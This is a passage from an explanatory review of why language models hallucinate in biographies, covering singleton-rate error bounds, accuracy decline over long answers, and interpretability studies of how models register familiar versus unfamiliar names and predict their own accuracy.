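More efficient learning doesn't help a model recall a fact that its training data doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used a classic statistical estimate to work out how often such gaps should cause errors. The share of a large random sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item drawn will be new.

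Suppose 10,000 statements in the training data each give somebody's birthday. Of these, 2,000 are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 8,000 cover 1,000 people eight times each. The singleton rate is 2,000/10,000, or 20%, even though two thirds of the 3,000 people have a birthday that appears only once. So about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays were not in the training data.

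For those people, any date the model gives is a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model can avoid the error only by declining to answer. But if the training text contains few refusals, a model that imitates it will rarely decline.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a bound that allows for questions and for answers of "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

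$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of answers that are wrong, sr is the singleton rate, and $N$ is the number of training examples. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It considers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/\min_c|E_c|$, and is the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often one of them occurs in the training distribution. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

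In the birthday example, the bound turns out to be useless. With $N = 10{,}000$, the third term is 0.90, so the floor is below zero. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, that term shrinks to about 0.015, and

$$\text{err} \geq 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta \approx 0.18 - \delta$$

A well-calibrated base model (one that has had only pre-training) would then get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so this lower bound can't be raised much. A model could remember the birthday of everyone who appeared once and still be wrong about people it never saw. The number of singletons helps to estimate how many such people there are.

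The original bound in Kalai and Vempala is not useful for birthdays at any sample size, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods, which is about 0.82 for birthdays. It suits facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

Both results rest on idealised assumptions. The 2025 theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each answer can be written only one way, that questions come up as often as they did in training, and that every correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data is messier. But the last assumption can make the error floor too high for biographies, since a model can often guess a nationality from a name.

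*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in practice and found that its size varied considerably with the model and the data. The paper's conclusions therefore concern the general pattern, and the 18% in the example is not a prediction for a real system.

The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable either. A system that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound doesn't apply to it because it declines far more often than the training text does, which makes it badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Later training can also make a chat model decline more often.

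The bound also does not cover errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pre-training to cause those errors, although limited model capacity still might. Many of the facts on the Wikipedia pages of the people in the FActScore study probably appear elsewhere too. When a model gets such a fact wrong, too few exposures seem a more likely cause. The statistical argument applies better to details that were never in the training data.

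### Why a model fills the gap

Biographies of unfamiliar people still follow a familiar form. In the experiments on invented people, the model learned what kinds of birthplaces and employers to expect before it learned any individual's. Large language models are likewise trained on a great many biographies that give a date of birth, an education and a career. After "was born in", the training text nearly always continues with a place or a year, and hardly ever with an admission that the writer doesn't know.

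Pre-training rewards good predictions, which need not be true statements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about what named people had for lunch, most of those sentences will be false.

Chat models can do the same thing despite their further training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his dissertation, each gave a plausible computer science title, a university and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong.

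## Why later statements in a biography are less accurate

A model is usually more familiar with some facts about a person than with others. Hundreds of training documents may give an actor's nationality and profession, while only one mentions a minor award. Biographies tend to begin with widely repeated facts and move on to rarer ones, so if a model is more accurate on facts that appear more often in its training data, its accuracy should fall as the text goes on.

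In their human study, Min and colleagues found that later statements were less accurate in all three systems. They suggested that this is because the details that come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in pre-training data, and because early errors may cause more errors later. Their scoring rule may also have contributed, since it counts a true fact as irrelevant if it builds on a false one, and such facts can only come after an error.

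Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured the order of true and false facts in 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. For a biography of $N$ facts, with $s_i = 1$ if fact $i$ is supported and 0 if not, their drift score is

$$\text{SD} = \max_k \; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}(1-s_i)\right)$$

The formula scores each biography at the split that best separates true facts before it from false facts after it. A score of 1 means that every true fact comes before every false one. The average was 0.78, but this overstates the pattern because using the best split gives even randomly ordered facts a score above 0.5. A fairer test compares each biography with random reshufflings of its own facts. By that test, a little over 40% of the biographies had a significant true-then-false order.

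In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts. Precision rose from 35% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 45% for the largest, but drift scores were nearly the same across model sizes.

Some of the late errors are close to the truth. For example, a biography of the actor Matthew Perry was mostly accurate until it stated that he studied at the University of Southern California, where he had only intended to enrol.

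### Longer biographies by GPT-4o

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of the 183 FActScore people, varying only the requested length. Their automatic checker compared each fact with a Wikipedia page and searched the web for any that the page did not support. On 786 facts, the checker agreed with the majority of three human judges 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the FActScore scorer.

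Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500, so the share of false statements rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range.

These averages also give a rough estimate of the added text's accuracy. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, and a longer biography contains everything in the shorter one, the second hundred words would have a precision of $2 \times 92.2 - 94.5 = 89.9\%$ and the next three hundred an average of about 89.4%. So precision seems to drop soon after the opening and then stay nearly level. Zhao and colleagues' figures for single sentences fit this pattern: 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second and 90.8% for everything after the first.

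The checker may cause part of the drop by wrongly rejecting more true details late in a text, where the details are more obscure. Zhao and colleagues treated the drop as real and tested three explanations.

### Errors that lead to more errors

If one error makes another more likely, errors should come in runs. Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros for supported facts and ones for unsupported facts. They then calculated its autocorrelation, which measures how closely the series matches a copy of itself shifted by $k$ places. If $d_t$ is the value for fact $t$ minus the average over the biography's $N$ facts, the autocorrelation is

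$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \cdots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \cdots + d_N^2}$$

Suppose a biography has ten facts, two of them false. $r_1$ is 0.35 if the false facts are the third and fourth, and −0.28 if they are the third and sixth.

For GPT-4o, the average $r_1$ was about 0.1, and the values for larger shifts were close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had an $r_1$ of about 0.1, and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.18. A fact is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it is wrong, but an error barely helps predict the accuracy of facts further on. The small link between neighbouring facts need not mean that one error caused the next, because a single sentence about an invented film can split into several false facts in a row.

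In a second test, Zhao and colleagues introduced errors into the opening sentence and had GPT-4o write the rest of the biography. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall (91.2% against 90.8%). Zhao and colleagues concluded that errors have a weak, short-lived effect on later text and are not the main cause of the drop in accuracy later in a biography.

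That conclusion seems right for small errors. But the altered openings were still mostly true, and a wrong birthday has little to do with a film career. If an opening gave the wrong profession or described another person with the same name, much of what followed would presumably be wrong as well.

### Longer context

The second explanation is that a model has to take more and more of its own text into account as it writes, which might make recall harder. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second, which covered the person's career and was always about 200 words.

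The length of the first section made almost no difference to the precision of the career section. When the first section covered early life, precision was 92.50% after about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. When it covered personal life, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. Zhao and colleagues therefore ruled out longer context as a cause. But the test covers only the first several hundred words, so it can't show what happens in a text of many thousands.

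### Running out of familiar facts

The remaining explanation is that a model first uses the facts it recalls reliably, then has to fill the remaining space with details it recalls less reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested this by varying how many topics a 400-word reply covered. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate reply, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word replies, each with 200 words on early life and 200 on career. Both conditions produced 400 words per topic in total, but only the first required 400 words on a single topic in one reply.

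Precision was 86.0% with one topic per reply and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% with one topic per reply and 85.4% with two. In both cases, spreading the words over two topics removed about a sixth of the errors. All four scores are lower than the 90.5% for an ordinary biography of about 500 words, as one would expect if 400 words on somebody's childhood use up the well-known facts quickly.

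Zhao and colleagues concluded that running out of facts is the primary cause. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not measure how often any of the facts appeared in GPT-4o's training data. One of their examples also doesn't fit this explanation very well. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly stated that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, but the 100-word version had dated the start of his term to February 2010. The error was in a fact the model had already produced in the shorter text, rather than in a more obscure fact added to fill the longer one.

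In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small open models for five facts about a topic in one answer, and then for the same facts one at a time. Almost all the models were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time. Familiarity can't explain that difference, because the facts were the same.

In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, although another model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have put the easier ones first. Correct answers also came in runs: accuracy was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. A run of correct answers is partly a sign that the topic is well known, because half the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. The runs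 alone therefore don't show that errors cause further errors.

Tasks that require no stored facts provide better evidence that errors can spread. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. Accuracy still fell as the answers went on. In the DNA task, the researchers then changed letters that a model had already written and had it produce a later letter again. Adding errors to the earlier text lowered the accuracy of the later letter, and correcting earlier errors raised it by a smaller amount. The length of the answer also lowered accuracy separately, but 95% of that drop occurred within about the first 67 letters.

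How far this applies to biographies is uncertain. Every letter in the DNA task follows the same rule, so an earlier error gives the model an example of the wrong rule to copy. A wrong award in a biography gives the model no such example to copy when it names the person's school. Long summaries may be a closer comparison. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that summaries of about 800 words became less faithful towards the end, even though the model was given the source document.

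The model running out of familiar facts still seems the best explanation for the drop in accuracy in biographies of a few hundred words, since the other two proposed causes had little effect when Zhao and colleagues tested them directly. Running out of facts probably isn't the only cause, and it may matter less in longer texts or in tasks where each step depends on the last.

### How larger models write about obscure people

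A model that runs out of facts can do several things besides inventing more. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) sorted the facts in model-written text into correct, hallucinated and repeated. For biographies, they used Pythia models of different sizes and 25 people from each of the five FActScore popularity levels.

The larger models wrote more facts per biography, and more of those facts were hallucinated. The pattern was clearest for the least-known people. The smaller models more often repeated what they had already written. For better-known people, the models could recall more true facts, so they hallucinated and repeated themselves less.

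Ivgi and colleagues used list questions, such as asking for 25 planets in the solar system, instead of biographies to study the effect of training. Models trained on more text gave more correct answers and more hallucinated ones, and repeated themselves less. Further training to follow instructions mostly had a similar effect on repetition and hallucination.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Min and colleagues that larger models in the same family are more precise. Part of the reason may be that FActScore counts a true fact each time it appears, so a small model can keep its precision high by repeating true facts. Ivgi and colleagues count only the first appearance as correct. The two studies also used different models, and Pythia dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for current systems.

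The same three kinds of text tend to appear in order within a single answer. On the list questions, every model that Ivgi and colleagues tested tended to give correct answers first, then hallucinated ones and then repeats, far more consistently than chance. They did not test this order statistically on biographies, but Llama 3 8B's biography of the Spanish actress Elsa Pataky shows a similar progression. It began with her nationality and best-known films, most of them correct. It then gave the wrong names for her parents, listed two nonexistent older brothers, and ended by repeating earlier sentences about her films and marriage.

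### Comparing answers of different lengths

Suppose a model writes ten well-known facts about somebody at 90% precision, so that nine are true. It then adds ten obscure facts at 40% precision, of which four are true. The precision of the whole biography is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.90 + 10 \times 0.40}{20} = \frac{13}{20} = 65\%$$

The longer text has four more true facts but seven false ones instead of one. Two copies of this model that had learned the same things but stopped at different points would score 90% for the shorter text and 65% for the longer one.

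A difference in length can even make the better model score lower. For example, a second model might get 95% of well-known facts and 50% of obscure ones right. If it writes all twenty, it scores 72.5%, below the 90% of the first model's short biography. Comparing only the first ten facts from each would rank the models correctly, 95% to 90%.

Spataru and colleagues tested how much stopping early changes the precision of Llama 2 70B's biographies. When they cut each biography at the point that best separated true facts from false ones, the average length fell from 44 facts to 10 and precision rose from 45% to 82%, but the cut also removed 58% of the true facts. Nobody could use this method in practice, because finding that point requires knowing which facts are true. A cruder method ended the text as soon as the end-of-text marker was among the five most probable next tokens. It kept 43% of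 the true facts, about as many as the first method, but precision rose to only 58%.

A comparison of OpenAI models shows why the number of facts matters. GPT-4 had a precision of 54% with 48 facts per biography, and GPT-3.5 had 46% with 68. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 26 true and 22 false facts per biography for GPT-4, and 31 true and 37 false for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is the better choice for a reader who wants few errors, but its higher precision doesn't by itself show that it had learned more about these people, since some of the difference may come from stopping sooner.

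Researchers can deal with this by asking every model to write the same length, as Zhao and colleagues did, provided the models follow the instruction. They can also compare precision over the same number of facts from the start of each biography, or report recall alongside precision. If a complete biography in the first example should contain 20 particular facts, and every true statement is one of them, the short version has a recall of 45% and the long one 65%. *Beyond Precision* also gives more weight to important facts, so a model gains less from adding trivia.

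Weighting claims by importance matters because extra length can raise a score as well as lower it. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked precision claim by claim in answers that got the key information wrong. Precision started low and rose because correct minor claims gradually outnumbered the important errors.

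## How a model registers whether it knows a name

Once a model has read a person's name, its hidden states reflect how much it can recall about that person. Researchers have used these states to predict how accurate a biography will be before the model writes it. They have also altered the states to make a model decline a question it could answer, or answer one it would have declined.

### From a name to a fact

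*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". Each sentence names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model must supply the attribute. The researchers used about 1,200 sentences for each of two models that are now very old, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

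A language model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the last token is "by", and anything the model has stored about Beats Music must reach it through attention, the only mechanism that moves information between tokens. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to earlier ones in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the name reduced the probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

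They also examined what the hidden state at the name's last token contains. The model's final step turns a hidden state into a ranking of every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers applied the same step to the name's hidden state at each layer. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They calculated what share of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share rose across the layers to nearly 50%. Before the first layer, the share for the average of the name's token vectors was only about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

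Most of the added information came from the small networks that process each token separately. When Geva and colleagues switched off these networks at the name's last token in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%. Switching off attention there lowered it by less than 30%.

Attention in the upper layers then selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. In GPT-2, for 68% of the sentences, the answer was the top token in what attention added to the last position in at least one layer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's hidden state, out of some 50,000 tokens, so attention was selecting one attribute from many rather than copying the most prominent one. This selection also relied on processing in the earlier layers. When the researchers replaced the name's hidden state with an early-layer version, attention found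 the answer up to 50% less often.

To complete "was born in" in a biography, the model would have to use the same process to retrieve a birthplace from the hidden state at the subject's name. For an obscure person, the early layers presumably add little information there, so attention has little to retrieve. Geva and colleagues did not test this, because they kept only sentences the model completed correctly.

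The measure also counts related words, whether or not they are true of the subject. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a difference between names about which a model can recall facts and names about which it can't. A hidden state mixes many kinds of information in the same few thousand numbers, so they used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This is a small extra network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of fixed vectors, called directions, from a long list:

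$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is direction $j$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the direction is active, which is zero for most directions. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active directions})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten version of $x$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each active direction counts. Because only a few directions are active at once, people can read the texts that activate one of them and often work out what it stands for.

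The researchers used existing autoencoders for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open Google models from 2024. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels reflect what the model could recall rather than how often a name appears in its training data. They are somewhat noisy because a model can guess a fact correctly, or know an entity but miss the few facts it was asked for.

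For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

For example, a direction active on 70% of known films and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.65. They ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four types of entity, to find general directions and not ones that worked only for, say, basketball players. They reversed the subtraction to find directions for unknown names. The best directions of both kinds were in the middle layers.

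In the smaller Gemma model, the top "known" direction was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The top "unknown" direction was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the altered title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Unfamiliar names also tend to contain improbable sequences of tokens, so the directions might only indicate that a token was hard to predict. The researchers checked this on ordinary web text and found a negligible correlation between a direction's activity and the probability the model had given the token.

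The researchers repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the directions in all three models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table includes a further test of how the directions affect attention, comparing each direction with ten random ones.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" direction active on new songs | 6% | 22% | 13% |
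| "Unknown" direction active on new songs | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" direction raised attention to the name more than a random one | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| "Unknown" direction lowered attention to the name more than a random one | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On average, the directions respond to new songs as expected, but neither is a reliable test for a single name. In both Gemma models, the "unknown" direction did not activate on nearly half of the new titles. Some of these titles may already have been in the training data, since songs often reuse old titles or everyday phrases.

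### Changing whether a model answers

A direction could separate known from unknown names without affecting what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined some of them without any steering. When they added the "unknown" direction at the end of the name and on the tokens that close the question, the model declined almost all of them, for every type of entity. The same change also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom the model had previously declined to discuss.

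The effect of steering depends on the size of the change, $\alpha$. Without steering, the model stated that Leo Barnhorst, a player in the unknown group, was born in Berlin. At $\alpha = 200$, it replied that it had no access to personal details such as birthplaces. Above about 700, its replies began to break down into stray characters and word fragments.

The main experiments used values between 400 and 550, roughly twice the length of the hidden state. A push that strong shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not that it does so in normal use. In a second experiment, the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence about normal use because the edit adds nothing artificial to the hidden state. The unedited model probably relies on that direction when it refuses.

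The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had only been pre-trained, while Gemma learned to decline such questions later, in chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that pre-training had already produced.

Steering had a similar but weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that adding the "known" direction did not reduce refusals in Llama.

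The directions also affect the recall process that Geva and colleagues described. Attention in each layer is divided among several units called heads, and some heads in Gemma 2 2B specialise in extracting attributes from a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the "known" direction increased it. A model that wrongly registers a name as unknown might therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored. The evidence is weaker in Gemma 2 9B. Its top "unknown" direction lowered attention more than a random direction in only one test out of ten, although the second-best did so in nine.

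The signal has much less influence on a model's answers about what it knows. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly.

A model may recognise a name but be unable to answer a particular question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for directions that separate correct answers from wrong ones. They excluded questions the model had declined. In an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, the best direction, read just before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it was active where information was missing, as in a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

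### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and summarises the work in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are similar to the directions in a sparse autoencoder, and traced how the features affect one another.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default and lead the model to reply that it has too little information. A question about something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this default, so the model answers. When the question is about an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer.

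Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, the model quite consistently claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The same failure can occur without any intervention. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal even though the model has learned too little to answer. Anthropic identifies this as one cause of hallucination. In one case, Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

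This could explain a familiar pattern in biographies. Recognising a name commits the model to answering, but it may never have learned the details it needs. However, the circuit analysis used short questions, so it doesn't show whether the default refusal returns partway through a biography, when the model has no more facts to use.

The account is also incomplete. Anthropic estimates that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

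The two studies give good evidence that models of different designs distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and that this distinction affects whether they answer. The findings are less consistent about how. In Claude, recognizing a name suppresses a refusal that would otherwise happen, but adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the difference may come from the tools used or from how each company trained its model to decline.

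### Predicting a biography's accuracy from the name

Neither study measured how well the signal predicts the accuracy of a whole biography. Gottesman and Geva did, using the simple probe described earlier, which they call KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities).

To get the probe's input, the researchers gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name. They took the hidden state at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model, which would be layers 29 to 31 in a model with 40. They rescaled each entry of these vectors to run from 0 to 1 across the subjects in the data, and averaged the three results:

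$$z = \frac{1}{3}\left(\hat{h}_{29} + \hat{h}_{30} + \hat{h}_{31}\right)$$

Training then chose the weights $\theta$ that minimised the squared error $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot z))^2$ between the measured accuracy $y$ and the prediction $\sigma(\theta \cdot z)$. Hidden states from the first few layers predicted accuracy less well than later ones, which fits the finding that the layers gradually add information to the name's representation.

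Gottesman and Geva trained one version of the probe on FActScores and another on short answers. For the second, they took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and set $y$ to the share of a subject's questions that the model answered correctly. Across six models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B, the probe's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 on subjects left out of its training. The correlation between raw Wikipedia page views and accuracy was at most 0.32.

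For biographies, the probe's correlation with FActScore was 0.66 to 0.77. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line fit to the probe's score accounts for 44% to 59% of the variation in accuracy between people. The probe makes this prediction without any of the biography's text, so its score must reflect something about the subject rather than the individual claims.

The probe's lead over simpler measures is less certain. For Vicuna 13B, the adjusted page views described earlier came within 0.01 of the probe's correlation, and so did a probe on the output of the model's last attention layer. The test set was a fifth of a list of 500 people, so even if all 100 were scored, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.1, and a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful. The probe did beat the adjusted page views in every other comparison. For Vicuna's biographies, though, adjusted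 page views might work about as well as the probe, and they don't require access to the model's hidden states.

The probe trained on short answers also worked for biographies. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.62 with FActScore. For Vicuna 13B the correlation was 0.62, slightly below the 0.66 for the probe trained on biographies. Only one of the people in the FActScore data was also among the subjects used to train the short-answer probe. Most of those subjects don't seem to have been people, since only 1,092 of the 3,472 had a question about their occupation, and many others were films, books or sports teams. The hidden state therefore seems to carry a fairly general signal of how much the model can recall about a subject.

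### What the probe picks up

A high score could mean that a particular person is familiar to the model, or only that the model has learned a lot about a group the person belongs to. To investigate, Gottesman and Geva trained a version of the probe on the hidden state's vocabulary ranking instead of the hidden state itself, then kept only the 50 tokens that most affected the prediction. This reduced version still had a correlation of 0.72 with FActScore for Pythia 12B, but the correlation fell to 0.55 for Vicuna 13B.

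Tokens that raised the predicted score were often meaningful words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", while those that lowered it were more often numbers, abbreviations and fragments of words. Perhaps this is because the hidden state of an unfamiliar name has little content to promote, so fragments fill the ranking. But the positive words also indicate kinds of subject. Pythia answered questions about politicians and football clubs more accurately than average, and the probe may score a name higher partly because it looks like a politician's. That would help the probe predict average accuracy, but it would also make it score an obscure senator too highly.

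Training a model on more text about a subject tests more directly whether the score rises with exposure. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16, and the unchanged probe's score rose by 0.18.

In the same experiment, fine-tuning on one subject made the model worse at questions about others but barely changed the KEEN scores for those others. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers then took the hidden states of these names from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping most of the later layers. Accuracy returned to within about 0.01 of its original level. The information was still in the names' hidden states, but the later layers no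 longer carried it through to the answers. KEEN therefore measures what information the model has available about a name, which usually but not always matches what it will write.

The predictions also span a narrower range than the real scores. They tend to be too high when the model gets almost everything about a subject wrong and too low when it gets almost everything right, so a low predicted score is a better sign of relative risk than of the exact error rate.

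Researchers trained KEEN on measured accuracy, while others have trained detectors on corpus counts alone. KEEN is also limited to a single score per subject. A score of 55% for Napoleon would suggest that nearly half the claims in his biography will be wrong, but it can't show whether the name of his military academy is one of them.

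## A factuality detector trained on familiarity alone

KEEN's probe was trained on measured accuracy, so its success doesn't show whether it picked up signs of truth or only of a name's familiarity. Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *HALLUCANA*. They trained some detectors on whether a model had answered trivia questions correctly, and others on how often the contents of the same questions appear in the model's pre-training data.

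The four Amazon researchers hypothesized that a model develops an internal representation during pre-training of how familiar it is with particular combinations of entities. They also hypothesized that detectors trained to predict correctness rely largely on this representation, especially if they make their prediction before the model has written anything. If both hypotheses are right, a detector trained only on familiarity should predict the accuracy of biographies about as well as one trained on correctness.

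### Two sets of labels for the same questions

The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large public collections. Their entities overlapped with the FActScore data by less than 0.3%, so the detectors could not simply learn about the people in the later test. The main model was Falcon 7B Instruct, an open model from 2023 whose pre-training corpus, RefinedWeb, is also public.

The correctness labels came from Falcon's answers to the questions. An answer was labeled 1 if it matched the reference answer, or if either began or ended with the other, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer in different words therefore counted as wrong.

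For the familiarity labels, software marked the entities, dates and ordinal numbers in RefinedWeb, and Li and colleagues counted every run of three that appeared consecutively. Three entities identify a context much better than two. France and Argentina could appear together in a text about almost anything, but France, Argentina and the World Cup probably mean football. The researchers then found the same kind of runs in each question and its correct answer, looked up their counts $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in the corpus, and took the geometric mean:

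$$F = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a question and its answer contain four entities, which make two runs of three. If one run appears 100 times in the corpus and the other four times, the ordinary average is 52, but $F$ is only $\sqrt{400} = 20$, so the one rare run is enough to make the whole context count as fairly unfamiliar.

The familiarity labels agreed only weakly with the correctness labels. As a detector of correct answers, familiarity had an AUROC of 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on Natural Questions. Runs of three agreed with correctness slightly better than pairs did, and the researchers used this to support their choice of three. Correctness therefore had a small influence on how they defined familiarity, but they did not use it to label individual questions.

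Each detector was a small three-layer network that took hidden states from Falcon's last layer as input. One version, for use before writing, used the hidden state at the last token of the question. Another, for use during writing, used the hidden state at the end of the answer, after a second model had expanded the answer into a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris."

For the during-writing version, the correctness detector was trained on sentences containing Falcon's own answers, both right and wrong. The familiarity detector was trained only on sentences containing the correct answer, to keep information about Falcon's accuracy out of its training.

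### Predicting accuracy before and during writing

Li and colleagues had Falcon write biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore human study. They supplied the opening words of each reply, which ended in a colon, and the before-writing detectors read the hidden state at that colon.

AUROC requires two classes, but a biography's accuracy is a percentage. The researchers therefore ranked the biographies by a detector's score, dropped the lowest-ranked one, averaged the precision of the rest, and repeated this until none were left. If $A$ is the area under the curve of average precision against the share dropped, the normalised score is

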